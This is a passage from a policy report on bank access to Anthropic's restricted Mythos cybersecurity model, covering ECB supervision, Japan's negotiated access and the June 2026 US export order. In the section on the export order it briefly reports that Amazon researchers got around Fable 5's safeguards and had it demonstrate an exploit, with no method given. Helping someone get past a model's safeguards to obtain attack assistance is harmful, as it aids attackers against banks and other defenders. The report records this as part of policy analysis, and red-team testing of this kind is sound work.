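The ECB had spent several weeks asking banks how prepared they were. On 25 May it summoned them over Mythos, according to ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026). CPO Magazine's *ECB Warning to Euro Banks* reports that Luis de Guindos, the ECB's outgoing vice-president, said at a meeting late that month that banks were broadly not ready and needed to spend more on defence and timely patching.

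On 7 July Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the banks that the ECB supervises directly. The letter went to 110 banks, according to a Financial Times report cited in PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System*. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), Buch told each bank to assess the threat without delay and submit an action plan by 31 October, with named responsibilities, resources and deadlines. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), called this a "material escalation" of what the ECB expects.

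Buch also postponed an annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to February 2027 and offered to consider adjusting inspections case by case. These are modest concessions, but a supervisor can make them without anyone's permission. They free up time for urgent repairs, which often need the same staff who fill in such questionnaires.

The ECB's annual review then found weaknesses in cybersecurity and technology at 92 per cent of banks and gave poor scores to nearly three-quarters, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026). The poor scores are more worrying than the 92 per cent, because a thorough inspection of almost any large organisation will find something wrong. Many of the problems were also old. In July Buch had told banks to close the gaps left over from earlier inspections and from the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test, which took place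 well before Mythos existed.

### Can banks do without the model?

Buch listed six areas for the plans to cover. The last column below is a judgement, not taken from her letter, of how much early access to a restricted model would help in each area.

| Area | Examples of what Buch asked banks to consider | What early access would add |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed systems | List software and equipment, connect less to the internet | Little |
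| Flaws and patches | Scan for flaws, prepare for more frequent patching | Much for the bank's own code, little for shared software |
| Monitoring | Watch logs and network traffic for signs of a break-in | Some, since known flaws show where to look |
| Management and suppliers | Review budgets and staff, check that suppliers can patch quickly | Little, unless suppliers have access too |
| Layers of defence | Separate networks, restrict permissions, replace old systems | Some, by showing which old systems are most dangerous |
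| Recovery | Practise restoring systems, exchange information with other banks | Little |

The list mostly supports Elderson. A bank can disconnect an unnecessary server or rehearse a recovery without access to Mythos, and these measures also protect it against flaws that no model has found yet. Buch told banks to assume that attackers would get through the outer defences. If they do, separate networks limit how far they can go, whichever flaw they used.

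Lack of access hurts banks most when they search for flaws. Elderson wanted banks to look for even minor vulnerabilities with existing AI tools and fix them right away, because Mythos could combine minor flaws into a serious attack. But a bank with a weaker tool may not be able to tell which minor flaws combine, so it has to treat all of them as urgent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank has 1,000 minor flaws, 20 of which are dangerous in combination, and can repair 50 a week. It could fix those 20 in the first week if it knew which they were, but otherwise it would need 20 weeks to be sure it had fixed them all.

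Rushing through all 1,000 also makes outages from faulty patches more likely. The ESRB warned that a flood of serious flaws would force banks to choose between risking such outages and leaving systems exposed. A bank without the model has to make that choice with less information.

Buch was more cautious than Elderson about AI tools. She suggested using them "where appropriate", after a thorough assessment of benefits and risks and with human oversight. That is sensible for a tool that changes a payment system, but a long approval process may be riskier than the tool itself when the tool only reads code and lists suspected flaws.

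Elderson also suggested that banks learn from changes in the priorities of banks that have Mythos. If several American banks suddenly replace the same type of server, others can guess that something is wrong with it, but a confidential message naming the flaw would be much more useful. The secure exchanges of vulnerability information between banks that Buch called for would help more, provided that banks with access take part.

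The ECB was right to tell banks to act. The results of its annual review strengthen the point, since a model that finds more flaws is of limited use to a bank that has not fixed the known ones. But early access could still have saved months of work for a well-run bank with a lot of old private code, and nothing else on Buch's list would fully replace that access.

### Four months to catch up

In November the ECB published *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), an article by Wendelborn and three colleagues. They found that Chinese models had matched Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests four months after its April release, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). Only the most advanced models could handle the harder tests.

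Anthropic opened its scanning service in August, four months after the April launch of Glasswing. A euro-area bank that waited for the service may therefore, like a British one, have had no head start on simpler flaws, though it probably still had some time for harder ones. The ECB's deadline for action plans, 31 October, came almost seven months after the launch. Buch had asked banks to act before then, but a bank that waited until the deadline to start was late.

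The Chinese models can help defenders too. They are generally much cheaper than American ones, and users can often download and modify them. A bank that worries about showing its code to an American company, or about losing access through an export order, could run such a model on its own computers. It would still have to check that the model was safe, and it would miss the subtlest flaws.

The ECB authors expected attackers to have an advantage at least in the near term, because attacks are getting cheaper while defenders pay for the best models and regulation slows their decisions. Their figures on actual attacks provide limited support for this. The database they used covers publicly reported attacks that have a political dimension or involve critical infrastructure. It leaves out many ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, and which Buch asked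 banks to rehearse, among others. Its inclusion rules also became broader in February 2023, which may explain part of the later rise in recorded attacks.

Unequal access is one of several problems here. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, similarly wrote in *A Mythos moment?* that the medium-term risk depends on access to the best tools, the computing power to run them and economic incentives (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026).

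EconoTimes reported that by 7 December the ECB was still assessing the banks' plans and had promised to share its conclusions with them. On 3 December, Clancy (2026) reported in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* that there were calls for the authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to address poor patching by big technology companies. Banks can do little about that patching through their own action plans.

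### What EU law can require

The ECB based its demands on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. DORA requires them to manage the risks in their computer systems, test their defences, report serious incidents and control their technology suppliers. The law firm Linklaters described how the ECB was using DORA to press banks on cyber resilience in *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026). The European Supervisory Authorities, the three EU bodies that coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and markets, also relied on existing law in their *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026), which suggested measures that firms might take.

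DORA also lets EU authorities designate a technology company as critical to the financial sector, inspect it and recommend changes. But these powers cover only services that financial firms already use. DORA does not oblige a company to accept a bank as a customer or to offer it a model early. As ActuIA notes, the ECB has a framework but lacks a tool.

DORA may even make a restricted model harder to adopt. Before a bank relies on an outside service for an important function, it has to examine the supplier and plan for losing the service. If a foreign government can cut off the model at short notice, the bank needs a serious backup plan. A one-time search of old code is easier to justify, because the bank keeps the findings if it loses the model.

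The AI Act requires developers whose models could pose systemic risks to test those models, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. The ESRB saw the Act's interpretation and enforcement as "possible avenues" for dealing with some of its concerns.

One provision, Article 92, does let the Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it, if other information is insufficient to judge whether the developer complies or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. But the power covers only examining the model, so the Commission could not use it to lend Mythos to a bank in Lisbon that wanted to search its payment software for vulnerabilities.

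The Act also applies too late to help with early access. Its duties for developers apply mainly once a model is on the EU market, and in April Anthropic was not offering Mythos Preview to European customers. The Commission's legal position became stronger in June, when Anthropic began selling Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5. But the Commission's main remedies are still fines and orders to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it. It could use those powers to keep a model with dangerous hacking abilities away from customers, but not to order a developer to supply one.

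ENISA received Mythos 5 39 days after the Commission's enforcement powers began, so the Act may have given Anthropic a reason to help. The Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement", and nothing suggests that the Commission used Article 92. Talks had been under way since the spring, and Anthropic made its offer two months before the powers took effect.

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, may do more for shared software. It requires manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a product's life, although it does not fully apply until December 2027. Even banks without access to a restricted model should get better patches from their suppliers as a result.

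The EU could pass a law requiring developers to serve European banks on the same terms as American ones, but it would not override a US export ban. If the US government forbade Anthropic to supply a model abroad, the EU could fine the company or shut it out of the European market, but the banks would still not have the model.

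## Japan: access agreed through finance ministries

On 13 May 2026, the day Elderson confirmed that euro-area banks did not have Claude Mythos Preview, Reuters reported that Japan's three "megabanks" (MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and Mizuho Bank), the country's largest banks, would get it in about two weeks. *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (Yamaguchi, Uranaka and Nussey, 2026) cited a person with direct knowledge. The expected access followed talks in Tokyo between Japan's finance minister and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

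### From a meeting with the banks to a promise from Bessent

Satsuki Katayama is Japan's finance minister and its minister for financial services, which puts her in charge of the Financial Services Agency, the country's bank supervisor. On 24 April, 17 days after the launch of Project Glasswing, the agency hosted a meeting with the governor of the Bank of Japan, the heads of the megabanks and the stock exchange group, and the government's cybersecurity office. The banks said each could learn only so much about the threat alone, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). Katayama proposed a working group, which she likened to a "Japanese version of Project Glasswing", though no Japanese company was known to have the model.

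Bessent came to Tokyo in May on his way to China. Katayama had a two-hour dinner with him on 11 May and a 35-minute meeting the next morning, according to the Financial Services Agency. They discussed AI, and Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S. Finance Chiefs Affirm Cooperation over Forex* (2026) reported that they also discussed the yen, which Japan had been buying since late April to slow its fall.

Bessent also met officials from the three banks on 12 May. The US side signalled that it would "positively consider" giving them access, which the Japanese government had also requested, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. Ten days later, Katayama said Bessent had told her that Japan's government and financial sector would get access within about two weeks, and had then assured Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi that he would provide it as quickly as possible (Financial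 Services Agency transcript, 22 May).

Anthropic, a private company, still had to agree to the access Bessent was promising, and the banks were expected to pass security vetting and sign contracts with it first, according to a Nikkei report relayed in FStech's *Japan megabanks secure access to Anthropic’s restricted AI cybersecurity model*. Only weeks earlier, the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations, but a promise from the Treasury Secretary suggested that Washington would not object to these three banks.

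### Access arrives, then stops

The two weeks passed without access. "When they say two weeks, it sometimes turns into four weeks," Katayama told reporters on 29 May. She thought US officials might still be working out how to handle the coming executive order and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, according to the Financial Services Agency.

OpenAI had no such dispute and was the first to agree to provide access. Its chief strategy officer told Katayama that day that certain Japanese financial institutions would get GPT-5.5-Cyber, under a memorandum and in coordination with the US government. Katayama declined to name them, but *Japan's 3 Megabanks to Gain Access to OpenAI's New AI Model* (Jiji Press, 2026) cites sources who named the three megabanks.

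Access to Mythos followed on 2 June, when Anthropic announced about 150 new members of Project Glasswing. Katayama said they included the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026). She did not name the institutions, but the megabanks were almost certainly among them. Access came 21 days after the Tokyo talks and eight weeks after the launch, the same delay as between Bank A and Bank B in the earlier example.

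The banks could not make much use of the model at first. On 16 June the Japanese side was still setting up a test environment, and the US export order had already suspended the service. Katayama told reporters that the suspension was "not necessarily a major issue" because testing had barely begun. The late start limited the disruption, but it also means that ten weeks after the launch the banks had probably searched little of their own code with Mythos.

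She was more concerned that Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even for three days, might have increased the risk of attacks. The Financial Services Agency said Japan had asked Washington about this and had not received an official explanation. She wanted the US to treat Japan on a "most-favored basis", meaning at least as well as any other country, when deciding what to disclose.

On 24 June Katayama said that Bessent expected the service to return shortly. It isn't publicly clear when the Japanese banks got Mythos back. Anthropic had begun a rollout abroad by mid-July, which makes a return that month plausible. In August, *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) described the original access as a breakthrough but did not mention the suspension.

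The megabanks had other tools in the meantime. OpenAI was already supplying its model, and on 24 June Google offered them CodeMender, which finds flaws and patches them automatically. The offer came about five weeks before Google's planned worldwide release at the end of July. Katayama pointed out that Google has data centres in Japan, so banks would not have to send source code abroad, which had been a major concern in the financial sector (Financial Services Agency transcript, 24 June). The EU's talks with Anthropic had raised a similar concern about what the company could see.

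Having three suppliers let the banks keep working when one stopped. But all three were American, so a broader US order could have cut them all off at once.

### A working group of 36 bodies

The working group that Katayama had proposed in April first met on 14 May. Okasaka reports in *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats* that it had 36 members and that Osamu Terai, Mizuho's security chief, chaired it. Its job was to work out what to do when someone finds a vulnerability, how to defend against attacks, and how to cope with attacks that cannot be contained.

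The working group's membership is broader than the April meeting's. It includes two internet-era banks, Seven Bank and Rakuten Bank, and associations representing regional banks, credit cooperatives, insurers and securities dealers. It also includes the companies that build and run much of Japan's banking technology, such as NTT Data, Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC. Anthropic takes part through its Japanese unit. Okasaka reported that OpenAI does too, but the Financial Services Agency's official list, *Working Group under the “Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures”* (2026), names OpenAI's American company. The agency keeps the discussions secret because they concern security.

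Eight days after the first meeting, the agency and the Bank of Japan sent financial institutions nine short-term measures that the group had compiled. They asked top executives to get involved personally and suggested a timeframe of about a month. The supervisors did not need Mythos to act this quickly. Buch's letter to euro-area banks came more than six weeks later, although the ECB had already been asking them about their preparations.

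Much of the advice in the Financial Services Agency's *Request Regarding “Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions”* (2026) resembles the ECB's, but the request is more specific about three difficult choices.

Banks usually decide which flaws to fix first by a standard severity score and by whether an exploit exists. The request warns that attackers increasingly use flaws with low scores, so it tells banks to judge how each flaw could affect their own most important services, starting with those that customers reach over the internet.

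The agency also suggests that banks consider testing patches less, after weighing the risk of a faulty update against the risk of an attack. It accepts that this may cause more outages. If a bank cannot patch quickly, it can use a "virtual patch", a filter that blocks attempts to exploit the flaw. The filter protects only the connections that pass through it, and attackers may find a way around it.

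Banks also have to decide in advance when they would switch off a service. Closing an online bank overnight to repair a serious flaw will annoy customers, but an intruder could do far more harm. The chair of Japan's banking lobby warned in June that lenders might have to suspend cash machines and online banking if AI models became a serious threat, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026).

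The Financial Services Agency published an English version of the request on 15 June. Its English list in *Press Releases (2026)* shows no later publication from the working group up to November, though the group's members may have continued to meet in private.

### What reaches smaller banks and their suppliers

Smaller banks received guidance and representation through their associations. On 4 June, two days after Anthropic admitted the Japanese institutions, the Financial Services Agency briefed the credit cooperatives' association. It summarised the April and May meetings and urged the cooperatives to act on the nine measures, but did not offer them a model or any findings (*業界団体との意見交換会において金融庁が提起した主な論点* (2026), the agency's record of the points it raised).

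Katayama expected knowledge to spread through technology suppliers. A company that helps a megabank repair its systems usually has other banks as customers and can apply what it learns to their systems too. She also wanted the megabanks' lessons to go to the working group, whichever model they came from.

This should work well for shared products, especially the jointly operated systems that many small institutions use, because one repair protects every institution using them. It does little for a regional bank's own code. Confidentiality terms may also stop a supplier from telling one bank what it found at another, and Katayama acknowledged that these were contracts between private parties.

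The suppliers get early notice of the work and new demands from their customers. Under the request, banks should check that maintenance contracts cover urgent patches at night and on holidays, and that suppliers have enough staff when many banks need the same repair. In a hypothetical case, a supplier that serves 30 banks and can patch four a night needs eight nights to finish, which leaves the last banks exposed a week longer than the first. Giving the megabanks Mythos does not shorten that queue, but more engineers or an agreed order for patching the banks would.

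Banks can also exchange information through Financials ISAC Japan, a mutual-aid group for cybersecurity. The agency asks them to share their practices there, but does not ask them to share the vulnerabilities they find.

### What made the difference

Katayama thought Japan was moving about as fast as the United States. This overstated Japan's speed, because several large American banks were testing Mythos within a week of its launch. Katayama also said Europe "still appears to be hesitating", which is only partly fair. European officials had reservations about the terms, but euro-area ministers were discussing the lack of access eight days before Bessent's meetings in Tokyo, so Japan did not get access first by asking much earlier.

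Japan had one minister responsible for both finance and bank supervision, who could both negotiate with Washington and instruct the supervisor. The euro area had many finance ministers, as well as the Commission and the ECB. Japan also had a short list of obvious candidate banks, whereas the ECB directly supervises more than 100 banks and would have had to justify putting a few of them first. Both advantages probably helped, but Britain also has one finance minister and a handful of dominant banks, and its large lenders were still waiting for access in July.

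| | Japan | Euro area | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finance minister | Yes | No | Yes |
| Short list of obvious banks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Known promise of access from Bessent | Yes, in May | No | No |
| Mythos at large domestic banks | Admitted 2 June, suspended mid-June | None by 8 July | Few or none by 14 July |

Bessent's promise is the best-supported explanation for why Japanese institutions got access before British and other European banks. Anthropic's willingness does not explain the order, because it had planned since April to serve those banks too. Katayama credited her agreement with Bessent, saying the response had come within a timeframe that "reflects good faith" (Mondo Visione's *Anthropic And Cybersecurity* (2026)). She had an obvious interest in presenting the access as her achievement, but the sequence of promise, delay and access fits her account.

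Anthropic may have meant to include the megabanks anyway, in which case Bessent only cleared the way. Its June expansion covered more than 15 countries, and it offered ENISA a place at about the same time. Timing also helped. Katayama said the US Treasury had made considerable progress on "protocols" with the leading AI companies in the two weeks before Bessent's visit, so Bessent may have been able to make a promise in May that he could not have made in April.

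Other countries also had a channel to the Treasury. The finance ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met in Paris on 18 and 19 May. According to the Financial Services Agency's *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026), Katayama argued for access among "like-minded countries", nobody objected strongly after a detailed American explanation, and the ministers agreed to exchange more information among experts and look for best practices. That agreement fell well short of the specific promise Japan already had.

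### Canada, Australia and South Korea

Katayama said that participants in Paris had also mentioned the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as a possible framework for cooperation. The choice of framework would affect which other allies are included. Canada belongs to both the G7 and the Five Eyes, and Australia only to the Five Eyes. South Korea belongs to neither, so it would need an invitation or a bilateral agreement like Japan's.

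Membership has not reliably led to access so far. Britain is in both groups, and France, Germany and Italy are in the G7, but their large banks had to wait longer than Japan's. Canadian and Australian banks therefore could not count on their governments' alliances to get them access. Anthropic did not name the organisations it admitted in June, so its announcement does not show whether any were Canadian, Australian or South Korean banks.

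## The US export order of June 2026: allies cut off for 18 days

On Friday 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The company had released both models three days earlier, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing members. It switched both off for everyone, including Americans. Japan's megabanks had barely begun testing their Anthropic model when they lost access. On 26 June Lutnick let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the order.

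### Why a rule about foreigners stopped Americans too

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter required a licence to supply the models to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

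Anthropic could not comply just by blocking foreign internet addresses. In export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident (green card holder), so an Indian engineer in Ohio on a work visa counts as one. Her internet address shows roughly where she is, but not her immigration status. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

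Business customers made this harder. Many companies build a model into their own software, which sends it requests automatically. A bank's coding tool might send questions from staff in six countries through a single account, and Anthropic would see only the bank. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that they might have to find every such connection and work out which foreign employees could use it, even indirectly.

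Anthropic could apply for licences, but the letter required "individually validated" ones, which cover particular transactions. That procedure suits a shipment of machine tools better than a service that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people.

Officials may have wanted the worldwide shutdown. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* relayed reports that the aim was to make Anthropic withdraw the models entirely while the government assessed them. Export law was an indirect way to do this, since the order had to be written as a restriction on foreigners. Ten days earlier, President Trump's executive order had ruled out mandatory licensing of new models, but critics saw the export controls as a de facto licensing system, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

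### Is using a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of technology that foreign armed forces or spies could use, even if most buyers are civilians. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this by publishing a list, which exporters check to see whether they need a licence for their product and destination.

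BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation would normally need. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The public learned the exact wording of Anthropic's letter only because reporters obtained copies.

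Lutnick relied on two powers. One lets the department put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The other covers items that might be diverted to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear some factual basis. But the order required a licence for every foreign person, from a Canadian bank to a Chinese ministry, and the law firm found no precedent for doing that on such grounds.

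The order applied inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If an American engineer gives a controlled design to a French colleague in Texas, the law treats this as an export to France. The rule covers the release of technology or source code, the human-readable form of a program.

It is much less clear that a foreigner who types a question into Fable 5 receives any controlled technology. The user sends text to a computer that Anthropic controls and gets text back. Lawyers have discussed three things that might count as the export.

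| Possible export | What an ordinary foreign user gets | Fit with existing law |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights (the numbers that make it work) | Nothing, since the weights stay on the servers | Good, but a control would mostly affect Anthropic's own foreign staff |
| The model's answers | Text | Arguable, if an answer is necessary to make or use a controlled item |
| Use of the running model | A service | Weak, given what BIS has said before |

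Lutnick's letter restricted use of the models, which the government has the weakest legal case for controlling. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS advised that using software on someone else's computers is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions since. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

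Commerce could answer that use of a model can give away the technology through "distillation", which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this argument with the rules for ordinary software. With enough effort, a programmer can reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the deemed export rule still does not cover giving a foreigner the finished program. Copying a model through its answers is a similarly remote possibility for most users.

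Rozenshtein thought the government had a better argument about the answers themselves. Instructions for an attack might be "information necessary" to use a controlled hacking tool, and a user clearly receives them. But the letter did not name any such tool. The argument would also support blocking dangerous answers more strongly than blocking all answers. Fable 5's safeguards were already meant to block dangerous answers, so the government had to show that the safeguards were inadequate.

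Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, but Lutnick withdrew it a week later, before a court had settled the matter. Members of Congress had also demanded to know which laws the Commerce Department was relying on, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other departments had reviewed the order and that no such review was required. The Commerce Department had therefore cut off every allied user without formally consulting the State Department or the Pentagon.

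### How serious was the finding?

The government feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted organisations. Researchers at Amazon had warned of this. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had a financial interest in keeping the model on sale, which makes the warning more credible.

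David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, called the consequences grave. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had imposed export controls only when the company refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was narrow, involving a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

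By the end of the month Anthropic had tested this claim on other models, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but officials had the same report and could repeat the test. If the result is right, attackers could easily get elsewhere whatever help they lost when Fable 5 was switched off.

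The government could still reasonably worry that the next failure would be worse. Anthropic thought someone would probably find a method that defeated the safeguards across a wide range of tasks, but it thought this was true of every developer's models, and security researchers agreed. AI Village, a group that organises public tests of AI safeguards, argued in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that no developer could meet a standard of perfect resistance. The group also helped draft an open letter in which more than 80 security specialists asked Lutnick to lift the order.

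Officials' conduct before the launch also weakens their case. The US government and AISI had both helped test Fable 5's safeguards, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause it. Both accounts could be true if officials changed their minds after hearing from Amazon. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, wrote that the shutdown came within 24 hours of the complaint.

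The same official told Axios that another reason for the order was to keep the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This would have given the US government a deliberate head start over allied governments and banks. But according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, the shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from American defenders, including the National Security Agency. The agency lost its best tool for finding flaws before attackers did.

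Some of Anthropic's supporters suspected that the order was revenge. The company was still fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable abilities. Two weeks later, however, officials asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Their concern therefore extended beyond Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request rather than a legal order with penalties like the one Anthropic received.

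### What users actually lost

The ESRB was wrong to describe Project Glasswing as "effectively halted". The order covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said on the first evening that its other models, which included the older Mythos Preview, would stay available.

About 200 organisations had access to Mythos through the programme in early June, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. By 19 June several of them had told Bloomberg that they still had the preview, though heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* noted that only Cisco and Dragos were willing to be named. The upgrade to Mythos 5 stopped, but a member that had been searching its code with the preview since April could continue.

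Both named companies are American, so some doubt remains about members abroad. Japanese officials said their own service was suspended, although their banks had joined a week before Mythos 5 existed. The banks may already have moved to the new model, or Anthropic may have paused their access as a precaution. The ESRB's mistake would have been easier to make if European officials were hearing similar accounts.

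ENISA lost only an offer of access. On 1 July the European Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation to the agency had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

| User | Lost on 12 June | Regained |
|---|---|---|
| General public, in any country | Fable 5 | From 1 July |
| About 100 approved organisations | Mythos 5 | From 26 June |
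| Other Glasswing members, including those abroad | Mythos 5, or the upgrade to it | Rollout abroad under way by mid-July |
| ENISA | A pending offer | Mythos 5, announced 10 September |

The public lost less security help than the outcry suggested. Claude Opus 4.8, which already handled risky cybersecurity requests sent to Fable 5, stayed online throughout, so a bank outside Glasswing could ask it those questions directly. The bank still lost a better model for writing and repairing ordinary code, which also matters for security. The Next Web reported that British hospitals and financial firms had built Fable 5 into their work, but few of them can have come to depend on it after three days of access.

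The interruption disrupted plans more than work in progress. A bank deciding in late June whether to search its payment software for vulnerabilities with an American model had to allow for the chance that it would lose access partway through without warning, and that its supplier would get only 90 minutes' notice.

### No exemption for allies

The order exempted no ally. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that the order covered even the other members of the Five Eyes and people who defend allied networks.

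Britain, then led by Keir Starmer, asked within days for an exemption for British nationals and companies. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical", in a report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). The official said Washington was working with Anthropic to make the models safe for users everywhere.

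The official's concern about Fable 5 was reasonable, but it was a reason to withdraw the model from everybody, not to treat foreigners differently. If anyone with an account might get around the safeguards, exempting Britain would have given access to every attacker able to open an account in London, but an attacker could open one in Chicago just as easily.

It works less well for Mythos 5. Anthropic had already removed some safeguards from that model and supplied it only to organisations it had vetted, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was irrelevant to those organisations. The US government could have cleared a vetted British bank by name without exempting Britain as a whole. Two weeks later it did clear organisations by name, but Anthropic described them as American.

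Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, complained that "the most advanced AI in the world was cut off for everyone in Britain". He and Peter Kyle, the business secretary, both said the country needed stronger AI of its own. They did not publicly dispute the US government's right to act.

The European Commission was also restrained. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier acknowledged that the new models raised serious security concerns as well as helping with defence, according to Euronews (2026). But he said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. National politicians were blunter. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands all called for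 Europe to depend less on American AI, despite their political differences.

Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters, "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation," but added that countries would be doing something wrong if they failed to diversify, according to Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). He also compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis, when many banks had relied on similar risk models that failed together. The comparison fits banks that all search their code with the same AI model, since they would all miss the same flaws and lose the tool on the same day.

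European critics called the order a "kill switch". In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) disagreed, arguing that whether or not the order was justified, Washington had not aimed it at Europe or any other ally. The evidence mostly supports him. Americans lost access to the models too, and there is no sign that officials demanded anything from allied governments in return for restoring it. But losing a model does the same harm to a bank in Milan regardless of Washington's intent, and in June the Italian government had no agreed way to get access back.

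### A list of approved organisations

On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter allowing it to supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" without a licence. An annex listed the partners, and the permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under the original order.

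This solved the problem of checking nationality, because Anthropic now only needed to know which organisation a user worked for. It also had an odd effect on allies, since a Spanish engineer employed by an approved American company could use Mythos 5 but a Spanish bank could not, even if its security was just as good.

For these four days the US government decided directly who could use the model. In April it had objected to Anthropic's plans without any clear legal power to stop them. Now an organisation needed both an invitation from Anthropic and a place on Lutnick's list. Neither he nor Anthropic published the names or the criteria. Anthropic said only that the group consisted of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

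### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic and the government negotiated between the two letters. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background to reduce friction. But Amodei met Trump at the G7 summit in France, and Trump later said he no longer considered the company a threat to national security.

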